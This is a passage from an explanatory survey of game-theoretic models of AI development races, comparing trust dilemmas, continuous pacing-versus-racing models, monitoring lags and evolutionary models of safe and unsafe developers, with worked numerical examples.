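The game is a prisoner's dilemma if G is larger than c and a trust dilemma if c is larger. For example, G is 2 when A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. A perceived cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma. A cost of 3 gives a trust dilemma in which p* is 2/3, as in the worked example, and a cost of 10 lowers p* to 1/5.

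Greater perceived danger thus makes restraint an equilibrium, but racing always remains one too. This result assumes that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues list among their limitations. If the second country to accelerate raised the perceived danger from 3 to 6, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and mutual restraint would be the only equilibrium.

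They also consider a race that lasts several rounds, in which countries earn returns on less advanced AI until AGI arrives. Suppose each country commits to one pace for the whole race, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and c exceeds G by 1. On average, the countries then collect nine rounds of returns before AGI arrives. If accelerating alone earns just over 0.11 more per round than mutual restraint does, restraint is no longer an equilibrium. Modest commercial gains can therefore outweigh a danger that would otherwise deter a race. If countries can instead change pace in response to each other, the threat of permanent racing can sustain restraint, but only if each can detect what the other is doing.

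*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also written for RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding existential risks to the model can again create conditions for cooperation.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* represents the opposing view, with a payoff equal to a state's own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the strength of the rivalry. Suppose that racing adds 2 units of capability and restraint adds 1. The payoffs are then R = 1 − ψ for mutual restraint, T = 2 − ψ for racing alone, P = 2 − 2ψ for mutual racing and S = 1 − 2ψ for restraint alone. A state gains one unit by racing instead of restraining, whatever its rival does and whatever the value of ψ. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1. If ψ is below 1, both states prefer mutual racing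 to mutual restraint.

This payoff doesn't include the danger of disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a more distant one, so states put relative capability first. Adding RAND's shared cost would turn the game into a trust dilemma if that cost exceeded one unit and ψ were positive. The two analyses therefore differ mainly on whether governments will weigh a possible disaster when they choose.

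Competition between firms can also lead to either racing or restraint. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it first, and a firm that releases before its rival gets a larger market share. Depending on the parameters, premature release by both firms is either the only equilibrium or one of several. When there are several, Choi and colleagues attribute the race to fear of missing out.

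### When safety is a matter of degree

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team of AI developers choose any safety level s between 0 and 1, rather than one of two options. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

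Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leading team is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it then succeeds with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is above 1.

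A modest reduction in enmity modestly improves safety, and the improvement lasts as long as the reduction does. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 when enmity is 1, 0.4 when enmity is 0.75, and 0.6 when enmity is 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues don't prove that this equilibrium is unique, and it isn't when ties go to the leader and e is below 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6 in equilibrium. For instance, the leader may choose 0.4 because the second team has chosen 0.1, and more caution would lose the race. The second team has no reason to go lower, since winning would be worth less than 0.1 to it, while the leader's victory is worth 0.2. These equilibria form a continuous range rather than two regimes with a gap between them. The extra ones disappear if teams avoid any choice that is never better than some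 alternative and is sometimes worse. For the second team, a safety level of 0.1 is such a choice, because 0.3 is always at least as good. Only the equilibrium in which the leader chooses 0.6 then remains.

The same paper covers teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, and there are n teams, the equilibrium in which all teams behave alike has s = μ/(en), again up to a limit of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The probabilities rise to 67% and 83% when everyone knows everyone's capability, so in this model knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous.

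*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also examines the number of competitors, using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

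The abstract by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues refers to "the equilibrium allocation between speed and safety", which suggests one equilibrium for each set of parameters, but it doesn't state a uniqueness result. In their model, when a firm credibly commits to more safety, its rivals slow down too. This reinforcement can produce two regimes only if the response slope exceeds 1 somewhere, as in the curved-response model.

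*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents another recent model, in which labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. If one lab cuts its share to the level that would be best for all of them jointly, its rivals cut theirs only part of the way. In an illustrative scenario with three labs, racing carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, and a common rule on research shares reduces this to 4.1%. A partial measure, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, would reduce it only to 53.6%. These figures rest on assumed inputs.

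### How private uncertainty can leave one equilibrium

A trust dilemma has two equilibria if both governments know the payoffs exactly and each knows that the other knows them. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that slight private uncertainty about the payoffs can leave only one equilibrium. Economists call games with this kind of uncertainty global games.

Suppose, for example, that RAND's payoffs apply with G = 2 and that neither government knows c exactly. Each has its own estimate, which may be off by a few tenths. A government whose estimate is below 2 races whatever it expects its rival to do. With an estimate of 2.1, it would restrain itself only if it were more than 95% sure that its rival would too. But its rival's estimate could easily be below 2, and the rival would then race, so this government races as well. A government with an estimate of 2.2 has to allow for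 a rival that races at 2.1, and the same reasoning applies at each higher estimate.

The chain stops at c = 4, where p* is one half. A government whose estimate lies exactly on the dividing line between racing and restraint thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to fall on either side. If c is 4, those even odds are just enough for restraint. More accurate estimates shorten the steps, but the chain still reaches 4.

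In RAND's game, racing remains an equilibrium even when the danger is above 4, because no danger is large enough to make restraint the better reply to a racing rival. If restraint were the better reply at some extreme danger, a similar chain of reasoning would run downwards from that level and leave only one equilibrium at almost every level of danger. The selection rule in a symmetric game is that each government does what would be best if its rival were equally likely to race or to restrain itself, which means restraint if p* is below one half and racing if it is above.

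In the worked example, restraint is worth 2 at even odds and racing 2.5, so the rule selects racing, even though each government gets 4 from mutual restraint and only 2 from mutual racing. The table shows the same comparison for the other payoffs, with W = 1 in the third row.

| Payoffs | R | T | P | S | p* | Better choice at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | race |
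| Katzke and Futerman, illustrative table | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | restrain |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, D = 9, q = 20% | 0 | −1 | −1.8 | −2.6 | 0.44 | restrain |
| Abraham and colleagues, c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | race |
| Abraham and colleagues, c = 10 | 6 | −2 | −4 | −6 | 0.20 | restrain |

Where the rule leaves a single equilibrium, the outcome can still change abruptly, because a small change in perceived danger can move both governments across the line between racing and restraint. But there is no hysteresis, since the outcome reverts if the perceived danger returns to its old value. A sudden shift from racing to restraint would therefore not by itself be evidence of two stable regimes.

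The rule requires each government's private estimate to be accurate compared with what both learn from public sources. If both rely on the same published assessment of the danger, each knows what the other has seen, and there can again be two equilibria. The argument therefore applies better to governments that assess AI risks in secret than to those that assess them jointly.

In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström applied related reasoning to uncertainty about a rival's preferences. Most governments in their model would rather not arm if their rival doesn't, but a small fraction would arm regardless, and no government knows which kind its rival is. Under certain conditions, the only equilibrium is an arms race.

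Suppose, for example, that governments' belief thresholds are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.05. The roughly 9% with thresholds above 1 race whatever they believe, so a rival will restrain itself with a probability of at most 91%. Governments with thresholds above 0.91 therefore race as well, which leaves at most 74% showing restraint. Repeating this step leaves 44%, which is below every government's threshold, so all of them race. This result depends on the spread of thresholds. If 5% of governments always raced and the other 95% all had a threshold of 2/3, restraint by that 95% would still be an equilibrium.

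Baliga and Sjöström also found that if governments that always arm are rare enough, exchanging messages beforehand makes possible an equilibrium in which an arms race is unlikely, even though the messages are nonbinding and don't directly affect payoffs. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. They find that racing is the only equilibrium when trust is low, while racing and stopping immediately are both equilibria when trust is intermediate.

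### Movement between equilibria

To show how governments would move from racing to restraint, a modeller has to add a rule for how governments revise their choices. The same payoffs can lead to different results under different rules.

Suppose that in the worked example one government starts out restrained and the other starts out racing, and that each expects the other to repeat its last choice. If both revise their choices at the same time, they swap roles every round and never settle. If they take turns, the first to revise matches the other's choice, so both race from then on if the restrained government goes first, and both stay restrained if the racing government does.

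For the same reason, the belief threshold of 2/3 is not yet a boundary between basins of attraction. It determines how a government acts on a given belief, but not how the belief changes afterwards. It becomes a boundary in models of populations that copy successful strategies, where the fraction of the population that restrains itself replaces the belief.

Several arguments about AI races depend on a process of this kind. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team cuts safety a little in response to the others, but their model only calculates where the process would end. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race. Neither side can react to the other in a game of simultaneous choices, so this argument needs a model in which each state can see what its rival has done and respond.

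## A continuous race against a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study a race between two profit-maximising AI firms, each of which sees how far the other has got and can change speed at any moment. They suggest only in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

### Speeds, danger and profits

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A firm that pauses keeps its capability and can resume at any time. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm.

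Safety improves in the background. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. This safety level is the highest frontier capability that carries no risk of disaster. (It is a moving yardstick, and not a boundary between basins of attraction.)

While the frontier is above the safety level, a disaster can happen at any time. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on the distance D from the safety level up to the frontier. A constant hazard of 0.9, for instance, means a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time. The hazard can jump as soon as D is above zero. As D grows further, the hazard never falls, and each equal increase in D adds no more to it than the one before. Pausing doesn't end the danger, because the existing systems are still above the safety level. A disaster permanently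 ends both firms' profits.

Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), which rises with its own capability A_i and falls with its rival's capability A_j. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at a rate r > α − β.

The case used throughout has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples, and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety level. Its figures are calculated from the paper's formulas, and its units of time do not correspond to calendar units such as years.

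If both firms start on the safety level and race, their profits grow at rate 1, while discounting and danger reduce the value of those profits at rates 3 and 0.9. Each firm's payoff is then 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345, times its initial profit rate. If both keep to speed 0.5, profits grow at rate 0.5 with no danger, and the payoff is 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, times the initial profit rate. Both firms are better off if both hold back, but each must choose based on what it expects the other to do.

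### Racing, pacing and the two cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy develops at full speed in every situation.

Under the pacing strategy, tied firms race while they are below the safety level and move at speed g once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up, and if they are far above it, they race forever. A firm that is behind races until it catches up with the leader. The leader, knowing this, chooses its best response, which may be to wait for the follower or to race on.

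Both strategies depend only on the current capabilities and safety level. They form an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by departing from its own at any position, including positions the firms would never reach by following them. Economists call this a Markov perfect equilibrium.

The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which each strategy is an equilibrium. These conditions depend on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. If the actual hazard is constant, the two are equal.

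| Effective hazard | Which of the two is an equilibrium | In the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing only | below 0.5 |
| between the two cutoffs, inclusive | both | 0.5 to 1 |
| above (1 − g)α | pacing only | above 1 |

The lower cutoff comes from each firm's option to race forever when both are on the safety level. A firm that does this is always at the frontier, because its rival can't go faster than full speed, so the danger is the same as if both raced. The rival's capability is no higher than in a joint race, so the racing firm's profit is no lower. A firm can therefore secure at least the payoff of a joint race whatever its rival does. If that payoff is above the payoff from pacing together, permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium. With a constant hazard, racing together instead of pacing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of profits and adds the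 hazard to the rate at which they are lost, so racing is more profitable when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β).

The upper cutoff concerns a leader on the safety level whose rival will race regardless. If the leader slows to speed g for a while, it avoids the hazard during that time but gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because its rival's capability rises just as fast either way. Racing is the leader's best reply as long as the effective hazard is at most (1 − g)α.

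Slowing down therefore costs a firm (1 − g)(α − β) if its rival slows down too and (1 − g)α if it doesn't. Two equilibria exist when the danger lies between these costs. The costs differ by (1 − g)β, which approaches zero as β does. In this model, racing and pacing can both be equilibria because each firm's progress reduces the other's profits. As in a trust dilemma, a firm gains from restraint only when it can expect its rival to slow down too.

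In one of the paper's examples, a leader rejects a slowdown for this reason. The hazard rises in proportion to D, at a slope that makes the effective hazard 0.9. The leader is on the safety level with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader slows to speed 0.5, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. A rival committed to racing will then keep racing, so the leader has to race too. The slowdown is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing from the start, because the short period of safety doesn't make up for the lost lead.

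If the rival will pace after catching up, the same slowdown is worth 0.370 by the paper's formulas, and the leader should slow down.

### The starting position also decides

Even when both firms follow the pacing strategy, they don't always end up pacing. In the worked case, tied firms that are less than about 0.062 above the safety level pause and let it catch up. Firms that start 0.05 above it wait 0.1 units of time and face a 9% chance of disaster during the wait. Tied firms that are more than 0.062 above the safety level race forever, because waiting would mean a longer period without growth and with the same hazard, which would outweigh the value of the safety they would eventually reach.

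A large lead has the same effect. A leader at the safety level waits for its rival if the lead is below about 0.29. If the lead is larger, the rival would take so long to catch up that the leader gains more by continuing to race. The table gives both limits for other constant hazards, with the other values unchanged.

| Hazard | Equilibrium strategies | Tied firms pause from up to | Leader on the safety level waits with a lead of up to |
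|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | racing | never | never |
| 0.7 | both | 0.035 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | both | 0.062 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | pacing | 0.114 | any size |

The pacing strategy therefore creates two basins of attraction. If the firms start close enough to the safety level and to each other, they eventually move along it together and return to it after small disturbances. From other starting positions, the frontier moves away from the safety level forever. For tied firms in the worked case, the threshold between these two outcomes is 0.062.

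These basins are separate from the two strategic equilibria. At a hazard of 1.5, pacing is the only strategic equilibrium, yet tied firms that start 0.2 above the safety level still race until disaster. At a hazard of 0.9, firms that start on the safety level may race or pace depending on what they expect of each other, but firms that start tied at 0.2 above it race under either strategy. Trust between those firms can prevent disaster only if something also narrows the gap between the frontier and the safety level.

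Greater danger wouldn't be enough either. As the hazard rises, the distance from which tied firms will pause grows at first, but it never exceeds about 0.17 in this case, and it shrinks at very high hazards. This is because a pause doesn't protect the firms while they wait. If the hazard is high enough, disaster will probably come before safety catches up, so the firms may as well earn what they can in the meantime.

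This assumes that systems already above the safety level stay dangerous during a pause. If pausing removed the danger immediately, the 0.062 in the worked case would become about 0.29. The assumption holds for only some dangers from AI. A pause in training would prevent accidents during training, but it would do little about a model that criminals had already stolen.

When the hazard rises with D, a leader above the safety level sometimes does best by racing a little further before it pauses. Fudenberg and Koh show this for g = 0.9 and a hazard of 4.8D. An observer who saw only the first part of that path would conclude that the leader did not intend to stop.

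### Two kinds of safety progress

Faster progress in safety favours pacing. In the worked case, only racing is an equilibrium when g is below 0.10, both racing and pacing are equilibria when g is between 0.10 and 0.55, and only pacing is an equilibrium when g is above 0.55. As g rises, a firm that paces gives up less growth because the speed it must keep to is closer to full speed.

Whether a faster-rising safety level eliminates the racing equilibrium depends on the shape of the hazard. With a constant hazard, it does if the level rises fast enough, because the firm faces the full danger as soon as it is above the safety level, while the growth it gains by racing shrinks to zero as g approaches 1. But with a hazard proportional to D, a faster-rising safety level also makes a race become dangerous more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety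 advances almost as fast as capability can. With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, this happens for any hazard of up to 4D. If the hazard is between 2D and 4D, racing and pacing are both equilibria when g is close to 1.

Safety work can also make systems less dangerous at a given distance above the safety level, which has the opposite effect on the firms' choices. Suppose better safeguards reduce the hazard in the worked case from 0.9 to 0.4. Permanent pacing is then no longer an equilibrium of the kind in the theorem. Firms that would have paced along the safety level with no risk now race, and the probability that a disaster has occurred passes one half after about 1.7 units of time. A government that wants firms to hold back would therefore have reason to prefer research that raises the safety level to research that makes exceeding it less dangerous. The argument is weaker if the firms were going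 to race anyway, because the lower hazard then just increases the average time until a disaster.

Patience also favors restraint, but only if the hazard rises with D. In that case, the highest hazards come late in the race, and a more patient firm gives them more weight. If the hazard is constant, the two cutoffs don't depend on the discount rate.

### How quickly rivals must detect a race

In the setup so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. In practice, AI firms have internal models that outsiders don't know about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between developing a model and deploying it. Until deployment, a model stays hidden from the rival and creates neither profit nor danger.

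Both firms begin by pacing, with their deployed models at the safety level. Each keeps pacing as long as it has always paced and everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing. Otherwise it races. A firm that secretly starts racing can do so for L units of time before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps because both firms race at full speed from then on.

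Let B(L) be the payoff from such a secret race, counted from the moment when the first extra capability is deployed. In the worked case, the formula becomes

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9

The first term covers the period in which the cheating firm competes against models that its rival built while still pacing. The firm's profits then grow at rate 1.5, but discounting and danger reduce their value at a combined rate of 3.9, so the value falls at a net rate of 2.4. The second term covers the open race that follows, when the value falls at a net rate of 2.9.

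Pacing is worth 0.4, so it lasts only if the value of cheating, B(L), is no higher than 0.4. The two are equal when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so the longest lag at which pacing lasts is L ≈ 0.61. Cheating is worth 0.382 with a lag of 0.3, so both firms keep pacing, but it is worth 0.410 with a lag of 1, and pacing breaks down. At the longest lag, a cheating firm leads by about 0.30 when its rival finds out, which makes its profits 36% higher than if its rival had kept up.

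The tolerable lag falls quickly as the hazard falls. It is only 0.20 at a hazard of 0.7, and zero at the lower cutoff of 0.5. At or above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing with any lag, because overshooting the safety level is so dangerous that neither firm would do it even if its rival never responded. Monitoring therefore matters most at moderate hazards, where racing and pacing are both equilibria.

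Better monitoring makes pacing possible, but it doesn't by itself end a race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that joint racing remains an equilibrium for every positive lag, however great the danger. A tied firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone, since its rival would still be at the frontier. This result uses Nash equilibrium, a weaker requirement than the main theorem's because it tests deviations only from the actual starting position.

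They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag by reporting on internal capabilities. This would work in the model because the rival could respond before the cheating firm built much of a lead. But the evaluators would have to report to the rival or to someone the rival trusts, because a confidential report to the firm's own management would not shorten the lag.

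A hidden model is also harmless in this version, which leaves out some reasons for monitoring, such as the risk that a firm loses control of a model before releasing it or uses it to speed up its own research. In their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion about delay in a setting where a firm that stops can never restart. If firms observe each other's stopping immediately and each knows that the other is rational, the frontier stays below a definite ceiling. Delayed observation can push it past that ceiling and make ruin more likely.

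### Restraint enforced by the threat of a race

The strategies in the main theorem depend only on the firms' present position. If firms can also respond to the past, they can use a simpler rule called a grim trigger, under which both pace until either deviates, and then both race forever.

The threat is credible only if racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Giving up one unit of capability lowers the logarithm of a firm's profit by α and reduces its total exposure to danger by at most the highest possible hazard divided by 1 − g. Racing is therefore the best reply if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. In the worked case, the loss is 2 and the reduction in exposure is at most 1.8, so the threat is credible.

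Fudenberg and Koh show that, under this limit on the hazard, the firms can sustain permanent pacing from the safety level exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as joint racing. This must hold at every capability the firms will pass through, because otherwise either firm could abandon pacing later. The result holds even without exponential profits, provided that each firm's profit always rises with its own capability at a proportional rate of at least α and never rises with its rival's capability, and that total payoffs are finite. With exponential profits, the condition for pacing is the same lower cutoff as before.

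The trigger and the pacing strategy produce the same path but respond differently to accidents. If both firms misjudge and overshoot the safety level by 0.01, then under the pacing strategy in the worked case they pause for 0.02 units of time and continue as before, whereas under the trigger they race until disaster. Pacing is an equilibrium outcome under both strategies, but an attractor only under the pacing strategy. A treaty that lapsed entirely after any violation would have the same weakness as the trigger.

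Memory also permits arrangements that give the firms higher payoffs than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh construct one in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. It requires a constant hazard between the two cutoffs and an α greater than the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. A firm's profits then grow fast enough during its turn to outweigh both discounting and the hazard, so even a distant turn is worth waiting for. The worked case fails the second condition because its discount rate and hazard sum to 3.9, well above its α of 2. Both conditions hold when α = 3, β = 2, r = 1.5, g = 0.5 and the hazard is 1.

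This form of cooperation between the firms is more dangerous than pacing, which would have involved no danger, because the first firm to race rises above the safety level immediately. Since a disaster enters the model only as lost profit, an arrangement that is better for both firms can be worse for everyone else.

When the danger is below the lower cutoff, firms that start tied on the safety level race forever in every equilibrium, with no cooperation of any kind, if the discount rate r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). With α = 2 and β = 1, this bound is 5, so the result wouldn't cover the worked case with its hazard lowered to 0.4 unless r were also changed, for example to 5.

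### What changes if the assumptions change

The model has no safety share because it assumes that safety advances on its own. When a firm pauses, none of the researchers or computers it frees go to safety work. If they did, joint pacing would beat racing at lower hazards. For example, if moving them to safety work raised g from 0.5 to 0.7, the lowest hazard at which pacing beats racing would fall from 0.5 to 0.3.

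The firms might still choose not to invest. They share the same safety level, so each would benefit from its rival's safety research and could leave the work to the rival. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms divide resources between speed and safety, but Fudenberg and Koh describe that model as a static game, in which each firm decides only once. Neither model shows how the share of resources devoted to safety would change as two rivals respond to each other.

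The theorem also covers only two firms, and the effect of a third depends on how it changes the others' profits. If each rival's progress lowers a firm's profit at rate β = 1, three firms that advance together gain nothing, because 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Racing together then adds danger without raising profits, so the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to zero and three firms could sustain pacing at lower hazards than two could. If the three firms instead divide the same total harm between them, the cutoff doesn't change. A third firm doesn't make pacing harder to sustain in either version when all firms can see one another's capability. Extra competitors do make the race worse in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where firms share a fixed pool of resources. With more firms, though, each has to trust more rivals, and the model can't represent that difficulty.

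A less obvious assumption is that every disaster ends both firms' profits. If half of disasters left their profits intact, the hazard to those profits would be 0.45 instead of 0.9. That is below the lower cutoff, so the firms would race. Many of the harms people worry about, such as a cyberattack using a stolen model, might leave the developers in business. Legal liability would discourage racing by making firms bear more of the damage.

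Finally, the model leaves little room for outcomes between racing and pacing. One reason is that development costs nothing and a firm's payoff is linear in its speed, so the best speed is always 0 or 1 unless the frontier is exactly on the safety level. Another is the assumption that each equal step above the safety level adds no more to the hazard than the one before. If the hazard were instead 10D², the first steps would add almost no danger and later ones would add a lot. Two tied firms acting together, with the other numbers from the worked case, would then do best to hold the frontier about 0.13 above the safety level. This is worth 0.42 to each firm, compared with 0.40 for pacing on the safety level and 0.41 for racing. It would be a lasting intermediate outcome, although at a hazard of 0.18 a disaster would still happen after about 5.6 units of time on average. It remains open whether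 each firm would stick to it without an agreement.

### A race between states that someone can win

The race between the two firms has no winner, and both earn profits until a disaster occurs. States may instead be competing for a lasting strategic advantage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a dynamic race that ends when one state successfully deploys a technology and gains this advantage.

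Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3 and rises at random over time. In every period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology that its knowledge allows. The most powerful version available gives a better chance of winning than a weaker one but is more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, deployment is safe. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between them and lies between 0 and 1. In a disaster, both get −1.

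The laggard's choice depends on enmity and on how effective its inferior technology is. If enmity is low enough, both states wait until one of them can deploy safely. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning with its current technology, it waits until it catches up, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a wide gap. But if enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly effective, it gambles on deploying early. Catching up then reduces the risk, because the laggard can achieve the same performance more safely. In the firms' race, by contrast, a follower that races is harmless because all the danger comes from the frontier.

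Stafford and colleagues find numerically that when the temptation to trade safety for performance is in a middle range, states hold back if and only if they expect their rival to do so. Their main results assume that the states coordinate on the least dangerous equilibrium, so the risks they report are best cases.

They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and each attempt to deploy the most powerful available version carries some probability of disaster. A leader and a laggard both wait if that probability is above about 20%, and both deploy the most powerful version they have if it is below about 17%. Lowering the probability from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall, while a much larger reduction would make it safer. A similar effect occurs in the firms' race when a lower hazard removes the reason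 to pace, but there a faster-rising safety level can restore that reason. The states have no such level to keep to, and their knowledge grows at the same average rate whether or not they hold back.

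## Populations of developers that copy successful strategies

Evolutionary game theory drops the assumption that players plan. Each member of a large population follows a fixed strategy, meets others at random, and sometimes copies a member who is doing better. Successful strategies therefore spread even if nobody understands why they work. In the AI versions, the members are developers, and the models show whether safe development spreads or dies out.

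### The replicator equation

Suppose that a share x of the population holds back and the rest race, with the same payoffs R, T, P and S as in the games between two governments. Holding back then earns xR + (1 − x)S on average, and racing earns xT + (1 − x)P. In the replicator equation, a strategy grows in proportion to its advantage:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(R − T)x − (P − S)(1 − x)]

The factor x(1 − x) reflects the fact that copying needs both someone to copy and someone to do the copying. It is zero when everyone holds back and when everyone races, so both of these pure populations are rest points. Universal restraint is stable if R > T, because a few racers then earn less than everyone else. Universal racing is stable if P > S. If both conditions hold, the population is bistable, and the unstable mixture between the two has the same formula as the belief threshold in a trust dilemma:

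x* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

In the worked example from those games, x* is 2/3, so a population in which 60% of developers hold back ends up with everyone racing, while one in which 70% hold back ends up with everyone holding back.

If instead T > R and S > P, each strategy does better when it is rare. The same formula then gives a stable mixture of the two strategies.

### A race with a prize and a risk of disaster

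Several AI models build on the one that The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts present in *To regulate or not*. Two developers work through W rounds towards a final prize B, and in each round they also share a market worth b. Safe work costs c per round and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work has no such cost and proceeds at a speed v above 1, so it takes only W/v rounds. In each round, an unsafe developer has a probability q of exposure, in which case it earns nothing from the market in that round. A developer's payoffs for one round are:

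| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | qb + (1 − q)b/(v + 1) − c |
| Unsafe | (1 − q)vb/(v + 1) | (1 − q²)b/2 |

A safe developer and an unsafe one split the market in the ratio 1 to v, unless the unsafe developer is exposed, in which case the safe one gets the whole market.

A developer that cuts corners also risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is p for a developer that never works safely. The basic model assumes that only the unsafe developer bears this loss. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives some support for this assumption, arguing that many of the most severe risks from advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. In an extension where a safe rival also loses some of its earnings, the results for short races hardly change.

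The model has three strategies. One is always safe, one is always unsafe, and the third is conditionally safe, which means that it starts safely and then repeats its opponent's previous move. For the first two, the average payoffs per round over a whole race are:

R = B/(2W) + b/2 − c

T = (1 − p)[vB/W + (1 − q)vb/(v + 1)]

P = (1 − p)[vB/(2W) + (1 − q²)b/2]

S = qb + (1 − q)b/(v + 1) − c

The prize does not appear in S because a safe developer never beats an unsafe one.

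### Where the race has two regimes

In a short race, the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than b. The condition R > T then reduces to 1/2 > (1 − p)v, so a safe population is stable if

p > 1 − 1/(2v)

A population of unsafe developers is stable at almost any level of risk, because a lone safe developer has no chance of winning the prize. The always-safe and always-unsafe strategies are therefore bistable above this line, until p comes close to 1.

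For example, with a disaster risk of 0.75, the paper's values (b = 4, c = 1, B = 10,000, W = 100, q = 0.5 and v = 1.5) give payoffs of R = 51, T = 37.8, P = 19.1 and S = 1.8. This is a trust dilemma, and x* is 57%.

With these numbers, both populations are stable for risks between about 0.66 and 0.98. The threshold falls from 79% safe at a risk of 0.70 to 14% at a risk of 0.90. The model also shows hysteresis. An unsafe population stays unsafe until the risk rises above 0.98, but once it has become safe, it stays safe until the risk falls below 0.66.

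The conditionally safe strategy makes little difference in a short race. A developer using it falls behind an unsafe opponent in the first round and never catches up, so the strategy is bistable with the always-unsafe strategy over almost the same range, again with a threshold of 57%. Conditionally safe and always-safe developers behave identically towards each other, so neither has an advantage and their shares can drift.

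*To regulate or not* divides the range of risks differently. It compares the average payoffs of the two pure populations, which are equal at p = 1 − 1/v, and asks which strategy random copying favours, which changes at p = 1 − 1/(3v). The second line is where x* equals one half. It is the even-odds rule from the global games, and it doesn't mark a change in stability. For v = 1.5 the approximate ranges are:

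| Disaster risk | Stable pure populations | Higher average payoff | Favoured by random copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.33 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | both | safe | unsafe |
| 0.78 to 0.98 | both | safe | safe |
| above 0.98 | safe | safe | safe |

The paper calls the range from 0.33 to 0.78 a dilemma zone and recommends regulation there, but the kind of policy needed differs below and above 0.67. Below 0.67 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so safe development lasts only as long as the incentives stay changed. Above 0.67, a temporary programme would be enough if it made enough developers safe at the same time.

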